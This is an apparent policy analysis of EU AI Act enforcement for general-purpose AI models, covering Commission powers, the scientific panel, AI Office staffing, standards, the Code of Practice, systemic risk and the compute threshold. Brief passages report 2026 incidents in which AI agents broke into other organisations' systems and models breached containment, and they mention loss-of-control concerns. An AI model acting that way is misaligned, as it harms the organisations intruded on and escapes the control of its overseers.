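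If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 of the AI Act lets it request that the provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk as the Act defines it. An alert from the scientific panel is therefore not enough by itself, since the panel needs only a reason to suspect a risk. A withdrawal or recall doesn't require such an evaluation and need only be necessary and appropriate. This looks odd, because taking a model off the market is usually harsher than requiring a new safeguard. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding and accept as grounds for closing the matter.

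A provider that ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine. Before imposing it, the Commission must send its preliminary findings to the provider and hear its reply. The Commission bases the amount on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and takes into account any commitments the provider has made, including those under the Code of Practice.

The steps do not have to happen in order, and none requires an alert. The Commission can fine a company for refusing to answer questions even if its model is safe.

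### The first requests for information

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the scientific panel's qualified alerts to monitor models between August 2025 and August 2026, before it could enforce providers' duties. Providers already had to notify the Commission of their most advanced models during that year, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. But the Commission appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

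The Commission began using its enforcement powers within a month. Mondaq dates the first requests for information to 29 August 2026, while Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates them to Monday 24 August. The earlier date fits better with Euractiv's 26 August report, *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the Commission had first used its powers that week. Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn over the weekend of 29 August, which probably explains the later date.

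The Commission sent two sets of requests. One covered model safety and security, independent external testing, and how providers monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients of this set, although Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set, on transparency and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission asked each company for that summary and for an account of how it complies with EU copyright rules.

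Some news reports merged the two. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) presented the requests to more than 30 companies as a response to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) also linked both subjects to the same 30 firms. Most of the companies had probably just failed to publish a document, but readers could easily conclude that the Commission suspected all of them of losing control of their models. In the Rhein-Zeitung article of 9 October, Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and mentioned several Chinese firms, but did not make clear which questions the Chinese firms had received.

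Mätzler adds that the August requests were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems that the Office oversees, a company may ignore a "simple" request, but any answer it gives must be accurate. Article 91, however, requires providers of GPAI models to answer.

No source reports a qualified alert as of early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026) describes the panel's autumn work and mentions none. At a special meeting on 9 October, members discussed loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve their own successors. They then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment. On 23 November they met in person for the first time and discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation,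 weapons and loss of control.

The panel may have issued an alert without the public knowing, since the list of documents the secretariat must publish does not mention alerts by name. But the panel had little reason to issue one over the summer's incidents, because an alert makes the AI Office consider using its powers, and the Office was already using them. Alerts should matter more when the panel notices something the Office has missed, and there has not been much time for that to happen.

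### Criticisms of the design

Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, criticised the national quotas before the Commission had chosen anyone. Zenner, who runs the office of a German member of the European Parliament, wrote that member states had pressed for the quotas because the implementing regulation needed their approval. Because frontier AI is a young field, Zenner doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have a suitable expert. Zenner thought earlier EU expert groups had too many generalists who were close to public administration and far from the technology, and wanted people who had tested advanced models from outside the companies that built them, including researchers in their twenties and thirties.

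The seat numbers partly support this complaint. Half the panel's seats go to one expert from each of the 30 countries, so the Commission fills them without comparing candidates across countries. At most 12 seats can go to experts from the rest of the world, including the United States, China and Britain, where many of the leading developers and testers work. The Commission filled 11 of those 12 seats.

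Still, the quotas apply to nationality, not place of work, which makes them much less restrictive. According to La Tecnica della Scuola, only one of the three Italian members works in Italy, while the other two are at Oxford and Cambridge. The German members include Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests frontier models for deceptive behaviour. The Commission could also make an exception if a country had no suitable candidate, and Zenner urged it to do so. The Commission says the members' expertise covers capability evaluation, cyber offence and the measurement of computing power, and the panel is clearly not the group of generalists that Zenner feared. The Commission has not published the names of the candidates it rejected, so it is impossible to tell from the list of members whether the quotas kept out stronger ones.

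Staffing is a more serious problem. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, cited a Commission official who put the whole AI Office at 145 staff, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. About a month earlier, Virkkunen had told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 staff, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The three figures for the safety team are close, and the differences probably come from dates and ways of counting. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that about 35 people work on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the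 few companies that build the most capable models.

The safety and compliance teams together have 72 people, about twice Touzet's figure. That is still a small staff to oversee every GPAI provider in the EU market, including companies with far more researchers and computing power. In August the AI Office sent copyright questions to more than 30 firms, and its staff must review the answers while also investigating runaway agents.

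The Commission first responded by proposing 38 additional posts for the AI Office, about a quarter more than it has now, although these depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Virkkunen stressed that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds and that the EU's cybersecurity agency also helps. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what providers tell it. The Commission can also bring in outside evaluators, and its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on the qualifications and independence they would need. These measures are sensible, but much of this work was still in preparation four months after enforcement began.

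Extra staff would not remove the political pressure on the Commission. Soares notes that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened a "very big price". Most providers of the most capable models are American, so a fine under the AI Act would probably provoke a similar reaction. Before enforcement of the Act began, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission's leaders to use their new powers "with confidence and resolve", arguing that the rules would lack credibility without penalties in appropriate cases. An alert might help the Commission respond to political pressure, because the Commission could cite a vote by independent scientists as its reason for investigating.

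That would work only if outsiders believed the scientists were independent, but the panel depends on the Commission in many ways. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, provide the panel's secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission formally appoints the chair and assigns members to tasks, and the AI Office decides whether the panel gets documents and what happens to its alerts. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is a panel member and also the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. The rules on independence cover ties to AI companies in much more detail than ties to the Commission.

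The Commission explains in the implementing regulation that a joint secretariat is meant to make the panel efficient and that public declarations of interest are meant to make it trustworthy. Members serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from anyone. They choose whom to recommend as chair, and they can start work on an alert at any time without a request from the AI Office. Keeping the panel close to the Commission also makes practical sense, because panel members need to see confidential company files and the AI Office needs their advice quickly.

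These safeguards protect members' freedom to think and speak better than the panel's influence. The AI Office cannot stop 31 members from issuing an alert, but it can close the alert two weeks later without explaining why. The Joint Research Centre adds little independence because it is also part of the Commission. The payment rules also favour the Office's priorities over the panel's, since members receive no fee for assembling the evidence for an unrequested alert, even if it takes weeks.

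## Standards, codes and guidelines that give the legal duties their content

To find a provider at fault, the AI Office has to know what the provider should have done, and the AI Act seldom specifies this in detail. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable GPAI models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". One company might give its model a multiple-choice biology quiz that takes an afternoon, while another might pay outside specialists to spend a month trying to get dangerous help out of it. Both would have evaluated their models, and Article 55 doesn't specify how long a test should last, who should run it or what result should stop a release.

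EU legislators leave such gaps deliberately. Since 1985 they have limited much product legislation to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The approach suits AI, because a test written into the Act in 2024 would probably be too easy for the models of 2026. But companies therefore take many of their practical instructions from documents that no parliament has voted on.

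### Five kinds of reference material

Lawyers and engineers look for these instructions in five main kinds of document, which differ in who writes them and what a company gains by following them.

Harmonised standards are technical standards that private standards organisations draft at the Commission's request. For AI, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies, do this through a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. Experts apply to join the committee through their national standards body. Once the committee finishes a standard, Commission officials check it against the Act and the original request. If they are satisfied, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The standard has legal effect only once it is cited. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep,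 restrict or withdraw the citation.

The Commission may adopt common specifications as a fallback if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver a standard that neglects fundamental rights or departs from the request. Under the text of Article 41 that the Future of Life Institute publishes, it may do so only if it also expects no suitable standard within a reasonable period, and it must consult the Advisory Forum while drafting. Member states' representatives then vote on the draft. According to JD Supra's *Standardization for Compliance in the European Union’s AI Act*, the Commission must repeal common specifications once a harmonised standard covers the same requirements.

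The Code of Practice covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, with one chapter each on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission and the AI Board then confirmed that it was an adequate way to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55 (the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*).

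Commission guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the Act. One set, published to accompany the Code, covers key concepts such as what counts as a GPAI model. Guidelines don't bind the courts, but a company that ignores them risks enforcement action by the Commission.

Templates matter more than they appear to, because companies seldom volunteer information beyond what a form covers. The Code's transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, and the AI Office has a template for the public summary of training content.

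| | Who writes it | Legal effect | How it changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | Presumption of conformity, once the Commission cites it | The standards bodies revise it; the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation |
| Common specification | The Commission, with a vote by member states | Presumption of conformity | The Commission amends or repeals it |
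| Code of Practice | Independent experts | A recognised way to show compliance | Its chairs proposed a review about every two years |
| Guidelines | The Commission | Not binding | The Commission revises them |
| Templates | The AI Office or the Code's drafters | They set out what a provider reports | Their authors revise them |

### What a company gains by following them

The main legal advantage of following a harmonised standard is the presumption of conformity. Under Article 40 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, authorities must presume that a high-risk system or GPAI model that conforms to a cited standard meets the legal duties the standard covers.

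Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and has followed a cited standard on data quality. An authority that suspects the data were poor has to prove it, whereas a company that had used its own method would have to show that the method was good enough. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards describes the presumption as shifting the burden of proof onto public authorities. But the presumption covers only what the standard covers, so following the data standard would not help the company show that the employer's staff can oversee the software properly.

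Signing the Code does not shift the burden of proof. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so the AI Office may still find that a signatory's evaluations were inadequate. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance in another way. They know in advance which documents the AI Office wants, and the Commission can take their commitments into account if it fines them.

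No GPAI provider can claim the presumption yet. Marcelin, who writes for the European Parliament's research service, found that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for GPAI models and was pointing providers to the Code instead. Companies that build the most capable models therefore have less legal protection than makers of exam-scoring software may eventually have. This is a disadvantage for those companies but probably helps the AI Office, which would find it hard to challenge a model that had met an official but outdated standard.

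The FAQ on standards describes the presumption of conformity as unique to harmonised standards. This is correct compared with codes of practice, but the European Commission's *Article 41* attaches the same presumption to common specifications. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February that it was not planning to develop any common specifications, so the distinction has had no practical effect so far.

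### From Article 55 to the report on an official's desk

The Code's safety and security chapter turns Article 55 into ten commitments, each divided into numbered measures. In Measure 3.2, signatories promise to conduct "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" of each systemic risk, as the AI Act defines the term.

The Code's glossary defines best practice as whatever methods the providers of the most capable models accept as the best available. It defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A provider therefore cannot defend a weak test by showing that its competitors use the same one. The standard also changes as research advances, so a method that satisfied the Code when it appeared in July 2025 may not satisfy it today, even though the text is the same. This spares the drafters constant amendments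 but leaves companies less certain about what the AI Office expects.

An appendix sets requirements that are easier for officials to check. The people who run the evaluations need relevant expertise, which a doctorate or three years of work in the field can show. They should get at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than a model that has already been through the process, or the provider searched early and found nobody qualified.

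Under the Code, the provider decides what result should stop a release. It does this in its Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages risk across all its models. For each of the main risks, the provider defines measurable capability tiers. One tier might cover models that can explain published laboratory methods, and a higher one models that can guide a novice through producing a pathogen. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level. The provider sets out which safeguards it would need at each tier, why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and when it expects to reach the next tier. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. It must reassess the framework at least once a year.

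The Code thus requires the company to write down its reasons for accepting a risk. But a company could set its tiers so high that its models never reach them, and the AI Office would have to notice this and argue that the justification was poor.

For each model, or group of closely related models, the provider then writes a Model Report, which is the document officials read. It contains a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that argument would fail, all relevant evaluation results and any reports by outside evaluators. It must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what the model did instead of relying on a score. Providers must update the report for their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, is about to be replaced by a better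 one or is no riskier than a model already assessed.

Under the Code, a provider gives the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, but does not need the Office's approval to release the model. If the Office believes a provider is acting in good faith, the provider may send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. A model could be on the market for three weeks before officials see its test results. Providers publish only a summary, without commercially sensitive details, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

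### Where scientific findings enter

The Code does not name the Report, and the UN Panel did not exist when the Code appeared. Measure 2.1, on identifying risks, comes closest to a formal channel. Signatories must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the EU Scientific Panel, or other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed, "such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes". The network links government bodies that test advanced AI, including the British institute that houses part of the Report's secretariat.

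The AI Office decides which bodies count, because the clause covers only those it endorses. It could endorse the Report or the UN Panel without amending the Code, and signatories would then have to consider what those bodies publish about risks. Until it does, a provider can ignore the Report without breaking this clause. The duty to consider information is also modest, since a provider may read a finding and decide that it doesn't apply to its model.

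Signatories must also gather information that isn't tied to a particular model, and the Code lists literature reviews, forecasts and expert interviews among the possible methods. The Report is an obvious source for a literature review, but a provider could use other sources instead.

Research can have a stronger effect after a model is on the market. Under Measure 7.6, a provider must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its argument for acceptable risk no longer holds. The measure's examples include developments that undermine the provider's earlier evaluations and material improvements in evaluation methods. If an academic group publishes a technique that draws much more dangerous help out of models than older tests did, a signatory that relied on the older tests may have to repeat its assessment. This duty doesn't depend on an official order or on whether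 the technique appeared in a journal or an international assessment.

The only research report the safety chapter names is *Securing AI Model Weights* by RAND, an American think tank, and it appears only as an example of guidance on protecting models from theft. The UK's interim Report had been public for over a year when the final Code came out, so the drafters chose to leave it out, though the chapter cites hardly any outside literature. They did write that their list of risks takes "international approaches" into account, as the Act requires.

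### Who wrote the Code and who signed it

The drafters were probably a more important link to the Report than any clause in the Code. Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Marietje Schaake were the working-group chairs for the safety chapter, and six vice-chairs worked with them. Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) that 13 experts drafted the whole Code.

In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the safety chapter's chairs and vice-chairs write that the Commission had appointed them nine months earlier. Bengio was therefore helping to write the Code when the first full Report appeared in January 2025. The group wrote several drafts and took comments from providers, civil society and independent experts. It assumed that only about five to 15 companies would ever have to follow the chapter, which helps explain why the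 chapter could demand outside evaluators and weeks of testing.

Companies' published documents already described much of what the Code asks for. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared the safety measures in a draft of the Code with these documents. For most measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies, though it did not judge whether the companies complied. This overlap makes it hard to argue that the Code is impossible to follow, but it also suggests that companies' existing practices influenced the rules, which is a reason the requirement to go beyond best practice matters.

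Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported on the first signatures, on 1 August 2025. The Commission's own list, which it revises as it confirms signatures, names 21 companies, including Mistral of France and most of the large American providers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced that it would not sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

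Providers that refuse to sign the Code are still bound by the Act. Meta has the same duties as Google under Article 53, and under Article 55 for any model in the top group. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code, providers that don't sign must demonstrate compliance through other means. Officials will probably compare those means with the Code anyway, since there is no other detailed benchmark. Outsiders already assess developers against the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) applied one of the Code's appendices to eight developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

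Signatories also gain influence over how officials apply the text. They sit on a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that is supposed to keep its application consistent. The chairs had asked the Commission for regular reviews, emergency updates in very rare cases, and continuing guidance from the AI Office.

### When the standards are late

High-risk AI systems have no equivalent of the Code, and their standards are very late. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025, a deadline they missed. The Commission renewed the request in June 2025 with an August deadline, which they also missed. Marcelin reports that by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers. The request covers ten subjects, including human oversight and cybersecurity, and the other standards are still in development. The finished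 standard has no legal effect until the Commission assesses and cites it.

The drafts were part of the problem. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all of them and found faults with their level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. The committee could not borrow an existing international standard either. The obvious candidate for quality management was ISO/IEC 42001, which helps organisations set up a system for managing AI, but the Commission rejected it because the standard's understanding of "risk" and overall purpose differed fundamentally from the Act's.

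The Commission was also late with its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, which were due on 2 February 2026. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* reports that officials needed more time to provide legal certainty.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules. Virkkunen told reporters that standards, specifications and guidelines had to be in place first and that this was "not about backing down from the rules" (TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). Parliament and Council agreed, and the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

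| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI inside products that other EU laws regulate | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

There is a good case for the delay, because a small company that sells exam-scoring software can't easily work out what "appropriate" accuracy means and could be fined for guessing wrong. It might also pay for one compliance system in 2026 and have to replace it when the standard appeared. But standards are voluntary, and a provider may always prove compliance in another way. Because a private committee missed its deadlines, people turned down by hiring or credit software will go 16 months without protections that legislators had already agreed. The missed deadlines also gave companies that wanted weaker rules an argument they would not otherwise have had. TRT World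 cites media reports of lobbying by large American and European technology firms.

The Commission might have avoided some of this by adopting common specifications. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines, and a missed deadline is one of the grounds for adopting such specifications. However, a recital of the Act, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, asks the Commission to consider first whether the delay is due to technical complexity, and here it plausibly was. Commission officials, who had found many faults in the experts' drafts, would also have had to write something better themselves, and quickly. The Commission chose instead to support the committee and consider issuing guidance to fill the gaps.

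The GPAI duties, by contrast, began on time in August 2025, three weeks after the Code appeared. Thirteen experts wrote a usable text in nine months, while JTC 21 has published one standard in the more than three years since the Commission's request. JTC 21's job is harder in some ways, because it needs consensus among many national delegations and its standards must be precise enough for an authority to accept them as proof. The Code could refer to the "state of the art" and leave the rest to the AI Office. If speed matters most, though, the Code is the better model, and the Commission could still request standards later, once testing methods have settled.

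### Private standards and public rights

Standards for high-risk uses such as hiring, education, migration and policing always involve value judgments. A committee may have to decide, for example, how much more often a hiring tool may wrongly reject women than men before it fails the standard. Measuring the difference doesn't settle how much of it is acceptable. The Commission's checklist for assessing standards makes this harder, because it says a standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements but be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and a standard on discrimination can hardly do both.

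Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the European Ombudsman in 2025 that big technology companies dominate JTC 21's work. When the Ombudsman opened an inquiry, it noted that the public cannot see the minutes of JTC 21's meetings or find out whom its members represent. The group had earlier raised such questions with the European Commission (2025), which answered that it was "not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce.

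The group's legal argument rests on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and required the Commission to monitor the standards bodies' work in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that the public has an overriding interest in seeing harmonised standards because of their legal effects. The group argues that if standards are law, the people who write them should be as open as other lawmakers. It wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients.

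The European Commission accepted more responsibility in its February 2026 reply, saying that it must monitor the process and check the result. It reported that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. Ordinary people can comment on drafts during a public enquiry, and governments and the European Parliament can object to a finished standard. The Commission also defended industry's role, arguing that writing technical specifications takes technical skill and that companies are the main users of the standards.

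On the balance of interests, the Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the results are on a platform that requires a login, the committee's membership list doesn't give professional affiliations, and an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. Headcount is also a poor measure of influence, since a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for three years and a charity usually cannot.

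There is better evidence that outsiders have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group drafting the standards on risk management and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness. The EU pays both organisations to take part in standardisation. It also funds the environmental organisation ECOS, which mostly observes the AI work.

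The Commission argues that drafts and minutes can stay secret because a draft isn't law until the Commission cites it, so the Court's ruling doesn't cover them, and because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards. The legal point may be correct, but the committee has already made its choices by the time a standard becomes law. Participants must also promise not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from the meetings, whereas the Code names its authors on its cover.

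Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, accepted part of the Commission's answer. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, she credited the Commission with clarifying how it monitors the work, but pointed out that the Court has not decided whether the public may see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She continued the inquiry, and on 27 November 2026 she announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that she had asked the Commission to be more open. She cannot force the Commission to comply, but most of the AI standards are still unfinished, so publishing the experts' affiliations now would let outsiders see who is making these choices before they become law.

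## What "systemic risk" means in the law and in the reports

Signatories of the Code must evaluate every systemic risk that their models pose, so the meaning of "systemic risk" determines how much they have to do. The term comes from finance, where it describes the danger that one failing bank will bring down others. EU law and the International AI Safety Report both apply it to AI, but with different meanings.

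### The definition in the AI Act

Article 3(65) of the AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", that is, through the products other companies build on the model.

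High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This is a relative measure, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the Commission does not treat it as fixed. If the best models of 2026 can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure, a model released in 2029 with the same ability might no longer count as one of the most advanced, though it would be just as useful to someone who wanted to poison people.

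The requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced models also excludes some familiar problems. Chatbots that confidently state falsehoods do harm, but newer and larger models have generally done this less often than older ones. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, therefore finds at best "a narrow road" to treating such errors as a systemic risk under the Act. It more readily accepts large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk because companies use advanced models in so many areas, though it notes that research on whether larger models are more biased is mixed. EU law also uses the term in a second sense. The Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, obliges the largest platforms to assess "systemic risks", but without the limit to the most advanced technology or the condition about the EU market.

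Article 3(65) defines systemic risk, and Article 51 determines which models carry the extra duties. The European Commission's *Article 51* puts a general-purpose AI model in this group if appropriate technical tools, such as benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities.

When the Commission designates a model, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, it has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the size of the training data, the amount of computation, the types of input and output, results on capability tests, and the number of users. Companies have little guidance on how the Commission would weigh these criteria. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported, citing an internal document, that the Commission had given the criteria low priority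 for the year.

### Recital 110 and the Code's four named risks

The Act lists systemic risks in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, rather than in its binding articles. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties. The European Commission's *Recital 110* mentions major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security. It also lists risks that "international approaches have so far identified": deliberate misuse, loss of control, weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves or train other models, discrimination, disinformation, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city.

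The recital does not name these international approaches. They cannot include the Report, because its interim edition appeared after legislators had negotiated the wording. The declaration that governments issued at Bletchley in November 2023 is a plausible source, since it emphasised misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity at the "frontier" of AI. The Report also grew out of the Bletchley summit, so the law's list and the Report's contents are probably similar because they share an origin.

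The drafters of the Code turned part of this list into firm commitments. As CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, summarises the Code, signatories must always assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also look for other risks, and the Code gives examples, including discrimination and risks to public mental health, economic security, the environment and animal welfare. These count as systemic only if they meet the three conditions of Article 3(65), and the provider makes that judgement first. Discrimination and disinformation are therefore less certain to be covered under the Code than the four specified risks, although Recital 110 attributes them to the same international approaches as weapons and hacking.

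### The categories in the Report and the UN Panel's report

The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers crime and AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable output and loss of control. The Report uses "systemic risks" to mean those that result from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society and the economy. It discusses two of them, effects on the labour market and effects on human autonomy, which is people's ability to make informed choices and act on them.

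The AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers risks from biological weapons, but the Report's chapter on systemic risks does not discuss them. The Report notes the difference in a footnote, which describes the EU's version as "risks of large-scale harm". That phrase does not appear in Article 3(65), and it leaves out the requirement that the risk be specific to the most advanced models. The Report's closer equivalent is "emerging risks", its term for the frontier risks on which the 2026 edition concentrates.

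The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI arranges its findings in seven domains:

- AI science and its direction
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

These domains are subjects, not types of risk, and they cover benefits as well as harms. None has "systemic risk" in its title. The last column of the table gives the domain whose title best fits each risk.

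| Risk | Place in the Act and the Code | Place in the 2026 Report | Closest domain in the UN report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Recital 110; specified risk | Malicious use (biological and chemical only) | Security, systems and the environment (non-military only) |
| Cyberattacks | Recital 110; specified risk | Malicious use | Security, systems and the environment |
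| Manipulation | Specified risk; Recital 110 mentions disinformation | Malicious use | Human rights, information and democracy |
| Loss of control | Recital 110; specified risk | Malfunctions | None by name; the executive summary covers it |
| Unreliable output | Recital 110, as something that influences other risks | Malfunctions | Management, governance and reliability |
| Discrimination | Recital 110; example in the Code | Outside its scope | Human rights, information and democracy |
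| Environmental damage | Example in the Code | Outside its scope | Security, systems and the environment |
| Job losses | Not named; "economic security" is an example | Systemic risks | The economy |
| Emotional dependence | Not named; "public mental health" is an example | Systemic risks | Flourishing, autonomy and child safety |

The Act and the Report differ mostly in wording on the four specified risks. Losing control of a model is the same problem whether officials call it a systemic risk or a malfunction, and all three institutions think it serious enough to study. Radiological and nuclear threats are a small exception, because the Code's signatories must assess them but the Report has no section on them. The Code and the UN report include discrimination and environmental damage, but the narrower 2026 Report does not. The documents are harder to reconcile on job losses and emotional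 dependence, which each have a section in the Report but are not named in the Code.

### The computing threshold

Until the Commission develops capability tests for classifying models, the number that matters most is the training threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. For a common type of language model, the Commission's guidelines give a rule of thumb:

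C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the computation, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and then calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. Training a model with half the parameters on the same data takes 9 × 10²⁴, just below it. Only the provider of the larger model would take on the extra duties.

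The smaller model may already be above the threshold. The guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30%, so its true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵. The larger model would be above the threshold even if its true figure were 30% lower than estimated, at 1.26 × 10²⁵. Any later training adds to the total. If the provider used another 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations for fine-tuning (further training for particular skills), the smaller model would cross the threshold even if its original estimate were exact.

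Providers can also estimate computation from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. In one example, the European Commission assumes that Nvidia's H100 chip performs 989 trillion operations per second at peak and achieves half of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in a little over 23 days.

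Under the guidelines, a provider must generally count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. If it generates 100 artificial training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. If it builds on an existing model's parameters, it must include the computation used to train them. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments, the training of auxiliary models and the training of the "parent" model in distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one.

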